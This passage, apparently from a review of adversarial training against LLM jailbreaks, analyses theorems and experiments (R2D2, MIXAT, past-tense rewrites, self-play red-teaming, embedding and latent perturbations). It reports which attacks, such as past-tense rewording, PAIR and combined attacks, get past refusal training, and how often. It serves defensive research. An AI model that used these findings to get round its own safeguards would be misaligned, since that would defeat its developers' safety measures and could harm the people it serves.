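Coverage concerns which prompts the developer trains on. A narrower problem arises within a single family, where the attacker can use a longer suffix than any in training. Long suffixes are also more expensive to train on. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, needed 13.8 hours to train the open model Vicuna-7B against 20-token suffixes from GCG, and 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes. Their theorem suggests that short suffixes go a long way. To withstand suffixes of length of order $M$, it is enough to train on suffixes of length of order $\sqrt{M}$. ($M$ now stands for a length, not a cap on the loss.)

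They prove this for a much simpler model than a chatbot, a one-layer transformer with linear attention that does regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w^\top x_i$, where $w$ is drawn afresh for each prompt and each $x_i$ has $d$ coordinates. The model has to predict $y$ for a new point $x_q$. After training, its prediction has the form

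$$\hat y = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} A\, x_q$$

The average in brackets is a rough estimate of $w$, and the learned matrix $A$ determines how strongly the model relies on it. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift the $x_i$ in each one by up to a radius $r$, in whatever direction does the most harm. Fu and colleagues compare this to choosing tokens for a suffix, because if each token is its own coordinate, swapping one token for another moves a point by a fixed distance.

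The square root comes from the way training shrinks $A$. In one dimension, training against the attack amounts roughly to minimizing

$$(1-A)^2 + c\,A^2$$

where the first term is the error from relying on the examples too little and the second is the damage that the attacker does through them. Each shifted example pulls the average a little, so the total pull grows in proportion to the suffix length, and $c$ grows with the square of that length. The minimum is at $A = 1/(1+c)$. For large $c$, the trained $A$ is therefore about $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, up to a constant. An attack with a suffix of length $M_{\text{test}}$ then does damage proportional to

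$$M_{\text{test}}^2 A^2 \approx \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} = \left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

Their full bound on the error under attack is $O(d) + O(d^2/N) + O(N^2 M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4)$. They assume that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt and that $r$ grows like $\sqrt d$. They also replace the training loss with an upper bound, because the original problem is too hard to solve.

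With a training length of 10 and an attack length of 100, the ratio is $100^2/10^4 = 1$. It is also 1 with a training length of 20 and an attack length of 400, so doubling the training length keeps the ratio the same for attack suffixes four times as long. This calculation leaves out constants, and it doesn't show that training on ten tokens is enough to defend any real model against a hundred.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. A model that ignores its examples and always predicts zero has an error of $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ under any attack, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the data. Fu and colleagues' bound is always above $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, which is four times that error. The bound explains how protection should scale with length, but it doesn't distinguish a good robust model from one that always predicts zero, the regression equivalent of a chatbot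 that refuses everything.

In this setting, the bound holds for the worst possible suffix, so it covers new requests (new values of $w$) and later and adaptive attacks that stay within the length and radius limits. It doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the rest of the prompt, which are the most important case of a held-out family.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) gives some evidence that the idea also holds in less simplified models. It reports that adversarial training made transformers, including ones with the GPT-2 architecture, much more robust on the same kind of regression task, and that the robustness can extend to stronger attacks than those used in training.

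### Suffix length on real models

Fu and colleagues also trained five open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training at 20 tokens lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% at every attack length. For GCG attacks, the success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models.

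That agreement isn't evidence for the square root in particular, because almost any law under which longer attacks do better and longer training helps would produce a positive correlation with this ratio.

For two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.72 on Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.26 and 0.00 on Llama-3-8B, where neither was statistically significant. Training on GCG still kept their ASR on Llama-3-8B at 50% or below. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalize well to unseen ones. For two further suffix attacks, the correlation mostly vanished because training had cut their ASR to nearly zero, leaving little variation to correlate.

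The experiments also included two attacks that don't use suffixes, PAIR and DeepInception. DeepInception wraps the request in fiction. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for each length of suffix used in training.

| Attack | Model | No training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 42 | 55 |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
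| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception | Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on suffixes clearly helped against these left-out families, which the theorem does not predict. But against PAIR, nearly all the gain came from training on the shortest suffixes, and longer ones added little or nothing, so suffix length does not explain the protection there.

### Training on embeddings against attacks in text

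*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the regression model to study why training on embedding-level attacks, which take little compute, should help against attacks in text. It adds an embedding matrix $W$, so the model receives $Wx_i$ instead of $x_i$. In training, the attacker shifts the embedded examples by up to a radius $r$. In testing, the attacker shifts the last $M$ raw inputs by up to a different radius $\rho$.

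A shift $\delta$ in the input reaches the rest of the model as $W\delta$, so every input attack is also an embedding attack. Training against embedding changes makes the model less sensitive to them, wherever they originate. The bound on the error under attack is

$$O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + r^4}\right) + O(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained $W$, the factors by which it stretches or squeezes inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If all of them equal 1, the term $1/(1+r^4)$ falls from 1 at $r=0$ to $1/2$ at $r=1$ and $1/17$ at $r=2$. (This treats $W$ as fixed, whereas in training it can change with $r$.) The theorem requires that the embedding have no more dimensions than the input.

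For a fixed $W$, a very large $r$ drives the model's predictions toward zero. As in the suffix theorem, the model becomes robust partly by ignoring its prompt, and the bound does not penalize the loss of usefulness.

This result covers one kind of held-out attack family, since the training attacks change embeddings and the test attacks change inputs. It also holds for new regression tasks, and for any later or adaptive attack that changes only the last $M$ inputs and stays within the radius $\rho$. The theorem doesn't cover rephrased requests, which can change every token and the length of the prompt.

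Fu and Wang kept $r$ at 0.05 in all their experiments, so they didn't test the main prediction. They tested a secondary one, that robustness improves when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. They added a penalty on the spread of the singular values to ordinary embedding-level training and tried it on six models. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR of GCG fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna-7B, the ASR rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, while the win rate of the model's ordinary answers against a reference model's rose from 37% to 65%.

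It is hard to attribute these differences to the penalty because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. Varying the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 also had no consistent effect, which surprised them. They suspect the optimizer cancels out much of the change.

### An argument that some jailbreak always remains

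The results so far assume that the attacker can change only certain things. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) instead let the attacker write any prompt. They conclude that, under their assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will make it behave badly almost all the time.

They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

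$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. But a prompt $s$ changes the weights, because the model continues the text in the manner of whichever part was more likely to have produced it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved part after the prompt are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

Suppose that each sentence typical of $\mathbb{P}_-$ raises the logarithm of the second fraction by more than $\beta$ on average. Then a few sentences can outweigh a tiny $\alpha$. To bring the model's behavior within a margin $\eta$ of the ill-behaved part's, it is enough to use

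$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\eta} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. In tests on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. Taking 20 and 10, with $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough, even though $\alpha$ is only about two in a billion. Making $\alpha$ a million times smaller would add 1.4 sentences. Sampling 1,000 responses and keeping the best-behaved one would add 0.7.

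In their main experiment, Llama 2 13B chat changed its behavior after about three sentences. That experiment tested agreeableness, a personality trait, and a second set of tests used opposition to immigration. Neither is much like giving detailed help with a weapon. In the theorem, each score is for a single sentence, but a harmful answer may need pages. They also had no way to extract $\mathbb{P}_-$ from the model, so they substituted a separate copy fine-tuned to behave badly.

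Anyone can split a distribution into two parts, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The other two conditions are much stronger. The ill-behaved part must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the well-behaved part however long the prompt becomes. Adversarial training could in principle break the first of these two conditions, because if a developer trains the model to refuse after the prompts that favor $\mathbb{P}_-$, there may be no part left that behaves badly in every context. In that case, the theorem does not apply for any value of $\alpha$.

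So the argument rules out achieving safety by making bad behavior rare, but not by changing how the model responds to hostile prompts. Where its conditions hold, an adaptive attacker with a good enough model of $\mathbb{P}_-$ can succeed. It doesn't settle whether a particular held-out family or later attack will work, or whether a known attack will work on new requests.

Wolf and colleagues also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that training made bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, which would shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

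Wolf and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the suffix theorem, since Fu and colleagues restrict each change and their guarantee weakens as the attack gets longer. Under both theorems, better training can force the attacker to write more, but how much more differs greatly. In the regression model, doubling the length of the training suffixes quadruples the length an attack needs. Where Wolf and colleagues' conditions hold, even a millionfold cut in $\alpha$ adds only a sentence or two.

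## Experiments that train on jailbreak prompts

The theorems describe simplified models, so experiments are needed to measure how much protection carries over to other attacks in a real chat model. The obvious experiment is to train a model on one class of jailbreak prompt and attack it with others. Mazeika and colleagues did this in February 2024 with R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a model on GCG suffixes.

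### How R2D2 trains on suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues chose GCG because it was the most effective attack they had against robust models such as Llama 2. But GCG was slow, taking 20 minutes to produce one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-center GPU. This is a problem for adversarial training, which needs attacks that work on the current model, because each update changes the model.

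They borrowed a shortcut from earlier work on fast adversarial training and kept a pool of 180 half-finished attacks. Each entry pairs an attack prompt with the opening words of a harmful answer, which GCG tries to make the model produce. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 8 entries from the pool at random.
2. Run 5 steps of GCG on each one against the current model, continuing from wherever the last visit stopped.
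3. Compute the away loss on the harmful openings, the toward loss on a fixed refusal, and an ordinary fine-tuning loss on a set of harmless conversations.
4. Update the model to lower the sum of the three.

Every 50 rounds, the procedure resets 20% of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. The full run took 500 rounds and 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Optimizing 8 new suffixes from scratch each round would have taken 4,000 runs of 20 minutes each, or about 1,300 GPU-hours for the attacks alone.

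The saving means training uses a weaker attack. The pool receives 20,000 GCG steps over the whole run, or about 110 per entry, and resets discard some of that progress. A full GCG attack usually takes 500 steps on a single suffix. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG on the finished model, the attack still couldn't reach a low loss, and its ASR was 5.5%. By contrast, image defenses trained against a weak attack often failed against a stronger one.

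### What carried over from suffixes

They compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, which is also fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. The table gives the ASR in percent over the 400 text requests in HarmBench.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 66 | 14.2 |
| GCG (in training) | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt, another suffix attack | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreak templates written by users | 66.0 | 13.6 |
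| AutoDAN, which evolves such templates | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAP | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| Few-shot, where a model imitates earlier attack prompts | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

Training included only one of the attacks, GCG. But AutoPrompt closely resembles GCG, because both optimize a suffix token by token, so the AutoPrompt result is only weak evidence of generalization.

R2D2 training also lowered ASR on user-written templates, from 66.0% to 13.6%, but much of this drop may come from teaching the model to refuse at all, rather than from generalization to the templates. Zephyr's developers had trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers. It already complied with about 66% of plain requests, so the templates did not make it more likely to comply.

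A better comparison is between each attack and the plain request on R2D2 itself. Plain requests succeeded 14.2% of the time. User-written templates did no better, and AutoDAN did only slightly better, but TAP raised the figure to 60.8% and PAIR to 48.0%. Training on suffixes taught the model to refuse many requests it could recognize, but gave little protection when another model rewrote the request over several rounds.

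One possible reason is that GCG adds tokens after the original request without changing it, and a template usually contains the request word for word. A model could learn to spot the harmful wording and ignore the text around it, which would fail against PAIR and TAP because they change the wording. Mazeika and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they observed that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training might need several different attacks to produce robustness that generalizes.

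Adding an optimized GCG suffix to a request made R2D2 *less* likely to comply. The difference was largest for contextual requests, which come with a passage of background material. These succeeded 48% of the time when asked plainly and 21% of the time with GCG. An attacker who finds that the suffix hurts can leave it off, so the 5.5% GCG figure understates what even a mediocre attacker could get from this model. R2D2 may have learned to treat a string of odd tokens as a reason to refuse, which would help it resist GCG without making it better at recognizing harmful requests.

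Llama 2 7B Chat has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its developers used several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people look for prompts that break the model. In the same tests, GCG succeeded against it 32.5% of the time, while PAIR and TAP each succeeded 9.3% of the time. The comparison fits the idea that training protects best against attacks that resemble the training prompts, but it is only suggestive because the two models differ in much more than their attack data.

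### Training on rephrasings instead

*MIXAT* (2025) includes a more direct comparison. Alongside its main mixed method, it tests a simpler baseline, PAP-AT, which trains only on PAP's rephrasings. Another language model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, chosen at random, and the model being trained learns to answer with a fixed refusal. Because this doesn't require searching for attacks against the model being trained, training Zephyr 7B took under three hours on two A100s and cost an estimated $9, compared with $192 for R2D2.

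The next table gives the ASR in percent on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 points.

| Attack | Undefended Zephyr 7B | R2D2 (trained on GCG) | PAP-AT (trained on PAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 85.0 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 65.0 | 2.5 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| AutoDAN | 90.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| User-written templates | 100.0 | 45.0 | 57.5 |
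| Combined ASR | 100.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

Each model refuses nearly all requests that use the attack in its training data but complies with more than half of those that use the other model's training attack. An attacker who can try every attack gets either model to comply with 31 of the 40 requests.

PAP-AT generalizes to TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN, none of which it was trained on, though TAP and PAIR are also rephrasing attacks. User-written templates, which wrap the request in elaborate instructions, still worked more than half the time. PAP-AT also complied with 17.5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 2.5% of persuasive ones, probably because its training data included too few unmodified harmful requests. *MIXAT* gives this explanation for the same weakness in models trained mostly on rephrasings.

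PAP-AT is also weak against GCG on models other than Zephyr. *MIXAT* applied the method to six models, and on four of them the GCG success rate fell only slightly or rose. For example, it went from 70% to 67.5% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 47.5% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B, which are differences of one and two requests out of 40. On Zephyr and Mistral 7B, the rate fell by 30 points but stayed at 50% or more.

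On the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, combined ASR stayed at 100% after training. PAP, the attack used in training, still succeeded on 35% of requests, PAIR on 92.5% and the user-written templates on all of them. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% before training to 55% after it. Unlike Zephyr, Qwen2.5-32B did not learn to reliably refuse the attack it was trained on. The training settings could be at fault, so the result isn't good evidence that larger models generalize worse, but it does show that a recipe that works on a 7-billion-parameter model can fail on a larger one.

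### Two sets of figures for R2D2

The two tables give conflicting results for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues reported that TAP succeeded against it 60.8% of the time and PAIR 48.0%, but *MIXAT* reports 15.0% and 7.5%. If the lower figures were right, training on suffixes would generalize rather well to rephrasings.

A second test in *MIXAT* counts against this reading. It repeated the attacks on 40 harmful requests from XSTest, and the ASR on R2D2 was 87.5% for PAIR and 62.5% for TAP. Only the requests had changed. These figures can vary a good deal by chance, since three runs of PAIR against another defended model, one trained on embedding perturbations, gave 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%. But that spread is less than half the gap between 7.5% and 87.5%.

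The two papers also count successes differently. Mazeika and colleagues score every prompt that an attack produces, so if only one of five PAP rephrasings of a request works, it adds a fifth of a success. Every figure in *MIXAT* is a whole number of requests out of 40, which suggests that it scores each request once, and it gives PAP ten strategies per request. This would help explain why PAP's ASR is 24.3% in Mazeika and colleagues' paper and 65.0% in *MIXAT*. R2D2 also refuses most of XSTest's harmless questions, so some of its apparent robustness may come from refusing too much in general.

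These differences don't change the finding that a determined attacker using natural language can usually get past R2D2, although no suffix attack in either paper could do so reliably.

### The past tense

PAIR and TAP search for wording that works, but a much simpler change can be enough. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection, as questions about how people did such things in the past. They allowed up to 20 rewrites of each request and counted an attack as successful if any of them got a harmful answer.

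With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o rose from 1% for plain requests to 88% for past-tense rewrites with 20 attempts per request. ASR rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B, and from 23% to 98% on R2D2. A single past-tense rewrite worked 57% of the time on GPT-4o, so the repeated attempts account for only part of the effect.

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows for certain what their training data contained, so it may have included some past-tense examples. R2D2 is a clearer case because its adversarial training used only GCG. It had almost no resistance to the past-tense attack, which uses no search against the target and no odd tokens.

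A question about the past invites a historical answer, which might be of little use to someone planning a crime. When Llama 3 70B judged the answers instead, the success rate was 65% on GPT-4o and 56% on R2D2. Both rates are still much higher than for plain requests, but the size of the increase depends on the judge. The attack also succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning models of late 2024, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the answers were more general than an attacker would want.

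They also tried the future tense, which worked less well on most models. Its ASR was 61% on GPT-4o, 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 94% on R2D2. To explain the difference between tenses, they suggest that the fine-tuning data may contain more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events, or that models may have come to treat history as harmless.

Existing GCG suffixes from JailbreakBench, optimized on the open model Vicuna, succeeded 47% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of the time on the newer GPT-4o, according to the Llama judge. Under the same judge, the past-tense attack succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. So the newer model was much more resistant to a known attack but at least as vulnerable to one that nobody had yet published. These models are now old, but in 2026 Hu and colleagues still counted the past tense among the rewordings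 that get past adversarially trained models.

### What past-tense training repaired

To fix this weakness, Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They kept the refusal examples fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in. GPT-4 was the judge for the attack success rate (ASR) figures.

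| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense ASR | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred refusals closed the gap completely on requests that the fine-tuning had not used. It also caused over-refusal, which was limited mainly by adding ordinary conversations to the training data. The 394 refusals were mixed with about 19,300 ordinary conversations at a 2% share, and with about 900 at 30%. The 2% mixture looks like the best option in the table if wrong refusals matter, though the model trained on it still complied with about a quarter of the requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off.

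This tests generalization only to new requests under a familiar attack. It doesn't show whether a model that has learned to refuse past-tense questions would also refuse future-tense ones, or requests reworded in some other simple way. If each rewording needs its own few hundred examples, a developer can train against every known rewording and still have no protection against a new one.

Refusal training does not always fail in this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point to evidence that common alignment methods tend to generalize from one language to another. Switching languages seems like a much bigger change than switching tenses, so human intuition about which prompts are similar may be a poor guide to what a model will refuse.

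### More variety in the training prompts

If a model mostly learns to refuse prompts like those in its training data, a developer might try to make that data as varied as possible. Rainbow Teaming and WildTeaming, two methods from 2024, collect many kinds of attack prompts against a fixed model before any retraining.

Training on many variants of one class of attack may not protect a model against other classes. PAP-AT trained on 40 persuasion strategies, which probably helped it against TAP and PAIR, but GCG still worked. All 40 strategies produce fluent requests, and none resembles the optimized suffixes that GCG uses. A training set can look broad when measured by the number of strategies, or by how much the prompts differ in meaning, and still lack a whole class of attack.

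A fixed set of prompts also goes stale. Once the model refuses them, further training on them teaches it little, and attackers can look for whatever still works. Mazeika and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with fixed harmful prompts that had given negative results, and another that refreshed its attacks four times during training. R2D2 refreshes some of its suffixes in every round. (For the mixed method in *MIXAT*, preparing all the attacks in advance roughly doubled the combined ASR.)

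### Training the attacker as well

R2D2 updates its suffixes during training but keeps the same method of attack. Newer work also trains the attacker. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. Two other projects from 2025, AdvGame and WaltzRL, train more than one agent at the same time.

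In each round, the attacker rewrites a seed request. It tries to disguise the harm in a harmful seed and to make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's private reasoning, and automated classifiers judge whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. Reinforcement learning uses these judgments to train both roles, and because they share one set of weights, each update affects both.

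The harmless seeds stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. If the rewards for avoiding harm and for refusing correctly both have size 1, the defender gets 2 points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, 0 for refusing a harmless one, and −2 for giving a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless, so that the defender keeps seeing both.

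Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simpler version of the game. The attacker chooses a prompt $x$, the defender gives an answer $y$, and a reward model scores the pair between −1 and 1:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

$\pi_A$ is the attacker's strategy and $\pi_D$ is the defender's. A plain refusal scores 0, and they define an answer as safe if it scores at least 0. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe in this sense.

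The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below 0. If some prompt led to a score below 0, the attacker could push the average below 0 by sending only that prompt. The attacker would gain by switching, so the game would not have been at equilibrium.

This guarantee covers every kind of held-out attack, including adaptive ones, but only because the equilibrium assumes an attacker who would find any prompt that works. The attacker in training is a language model that rewrites requests and has no realistic chance of finding a successful 20-token suffix, so training could converge while such suffixes still work. Mądry and colleagues' guarantee for images has the same weakness. The theorem also relies on the reward model to judge what is safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

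The Self-RedTeam experiments used five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An attacker trained against a fixed defender drifted toward a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever seed it received. The self-play attacker produced prompts that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning, because a defender that is also training learns to resist each successful attack and the attacker has to look for another.

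The self-play models were also substantially more robust across 14 safety benchmarks than models trained on a fixed set of attacks. For models that their developers had already safety-trained, self-play cut attack success rates by up to 95%. That figure is the best case, and a model with a large cut on one benchmark could still have a high combined attack success rate over all 14.

Some of the benchmarks use multi-turn attacks, which the attacker never produced because the training game has only one prompt and one answer. Single-turn benchmarks made of reworded requests are a weaker test of generalization, because the attacker learned to reword requests. The attacker also didn't produce optimized suffixes, and R2D2 and PAP-AT give good reason to test these separately.

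## Experiments that train on perturbed embeddings and activations

R2D2, trained on suffixes, and PAP-AT, trained on rephrasings, each remained vulnerable to the kind of attack the other was trained on. A developer can instead train on continuous perturbations, which don't belong to any one class of jailbreak. Users can only send text, so this training is useful only if the robustness carries over to text attacks.

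### How continuous adversarial training works

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put this to the test with a method they call continuous adversarial training (CAT). The attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request, with the limit

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

They measure $\epsilon$ relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings. It was 0.05 for Llama 2 and Mistral, and 0.075 for Zephyr. Within this limit, the attack takes ten steps of

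$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^t)\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is a harmful answer and $\alpha$ is the step size. This is nearly the multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on images, except that it aims for one particular bad output and not just any error.

The search takes little compute because the model's output changes smoothly with the embeddings, so one gradient is enough to update all of them at once. GCG can also use a gradient to pick candidate token swaps, but it then has to run the model on 512 candidate suffixes at every step to find which swap helps. Ten steps of CAT's attack take 20 passes through the model, half forward and half backward, while the five GCG steps that R2D2 runs on each example take 2,570 passes.

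Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a whole training run takes 234,000 passes for CAT and about 166 million for R2D2, or about 700 times as many. They assume that R2D2 runs for 2,000 rounds with 32 attacks in each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 rounds of 8. With those smaller numbers, R2D2 would still take about 40 times as many passes as CAT.

The training loss has the usual away, toward and ordinary-ability terms. Xhonneux and colleagues couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful with the *HarmBench* form of the away term, so they used the plain logarithm. The logarithm can fall without limit, so they also set a cutoff beyond which it has almost no further effect. Without the cutoff, the away term tended to dominate the loss and the model stopped answering harmless requests.

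Strictly, the limit on $\delta_i$ is too small to cover even a one-word change to the prompt. If two token embeddings have the same length and point in unrelated directions, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length, or 19 times the limit for Zephyr. So a model could resist every allowed perturbation and still fail when an attacker swaps one token, though only experiments can show whether it does.

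### What carried over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked five models on 40 HarmBench requests before and after CAT, using attacks absent from training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
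| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

GCG became much less effective on every model, which is strong evidence that robustness to embedding perturbations can extend to adversarial suffixes. PAIR's ASR, however, didn't change on Phi-3-mini and barely fell on Mistral. It fell more on Zephyr, but that result may be unreliable, because PAIR's ASR on the same model ranged from 5% to 42.5% across repeated runs in *MIXAT*.

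As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same kind of data without perturbations. The GCG success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, so in this experiment the perturbations, not the extra refusal examples, made the models more robust.

They ran this control with CAPO, a variant of CAT that compares the model with its original version instead of training on ordinary conversations. With perturbations, CAPO reduced the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against Phi-3-mini to 0%. The paper's text describes this model as fully robust to every attack tried, but its results table lists a 17.5% success rate for an attack that puts 64 examples of compliance before the request.

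Training Gemma with one attack step protected it against GCG about as well as training with ten. GCG was the only attack in this test, so the result doesn't rule out the catastrophic overfitting seen in image classifiers.

When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation $\delta_i$, the attack broke every model. This is mildly reassuring, since it means that the gradients still work and the robustness isn't illusory, as it was in many image defenses. It also means that the protection fails somewhere beyond the limit. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give, and all of them came from versions of Gemma.

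The models had also picked up the style of their training data. HarmBench requests are mostly commands, and when Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with the models, the models tended to refuse commands but answer the same requests phrased as polite questions, whether harmful or not. The problem looked smaller in a measured test with politely worded harmful requests. The ASR was 0% on the CAT version of Zephyr and 15% on that of Mistral, compared with 52.5% and 42.5% before training, although the classifier missed some harmful answers.

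### Perturbing the hidden activations

Embeddings are only the first layer of numbers in a language model. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the change deeper in the network, where the model's internal states may represent something closer to concepts than to words. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

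$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the part of the network below the chosen layer and $g$ is the part above it.

Many of the perturbed states don't correspond to any possible input, which Casper and colleagues count as an advantage. They want to protect against failures that no known input triggers, not against attackers who can edit activations. A perturbation inside the network might trigger such a failure without the developer having to know which prompt would.

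One experiment tested latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's activations, on an ImageNet classifier with eighteen held-out attacks from Kaufmann's suite of unforeseen attacks. LAT improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy 68% more than training on pixel perturbations did. Training on pixel perturbations made the classifier less robust to these attacks in most cases.

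LAT's advantage nearly disappeared for a text classifier, where it improved the trade-off on human-written adversarial passages only 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did. Casper and colleagues also tried perturbing several layers and kept one that performed well on both clean and adversarial inputs. If they judged robustness by the held-out attacks, those attacks were not fully held out.

In that work, the attack only raises the model's loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead perturbs the activations over the prompt to make a given harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to refuse under that perturbation. The attack perturbs four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit at each one.

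Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned with refusal training alone and, separately, with refusal training plus perturbations of both the embeddings and the activations. Attack success rates (ASR) are in percent.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
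| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
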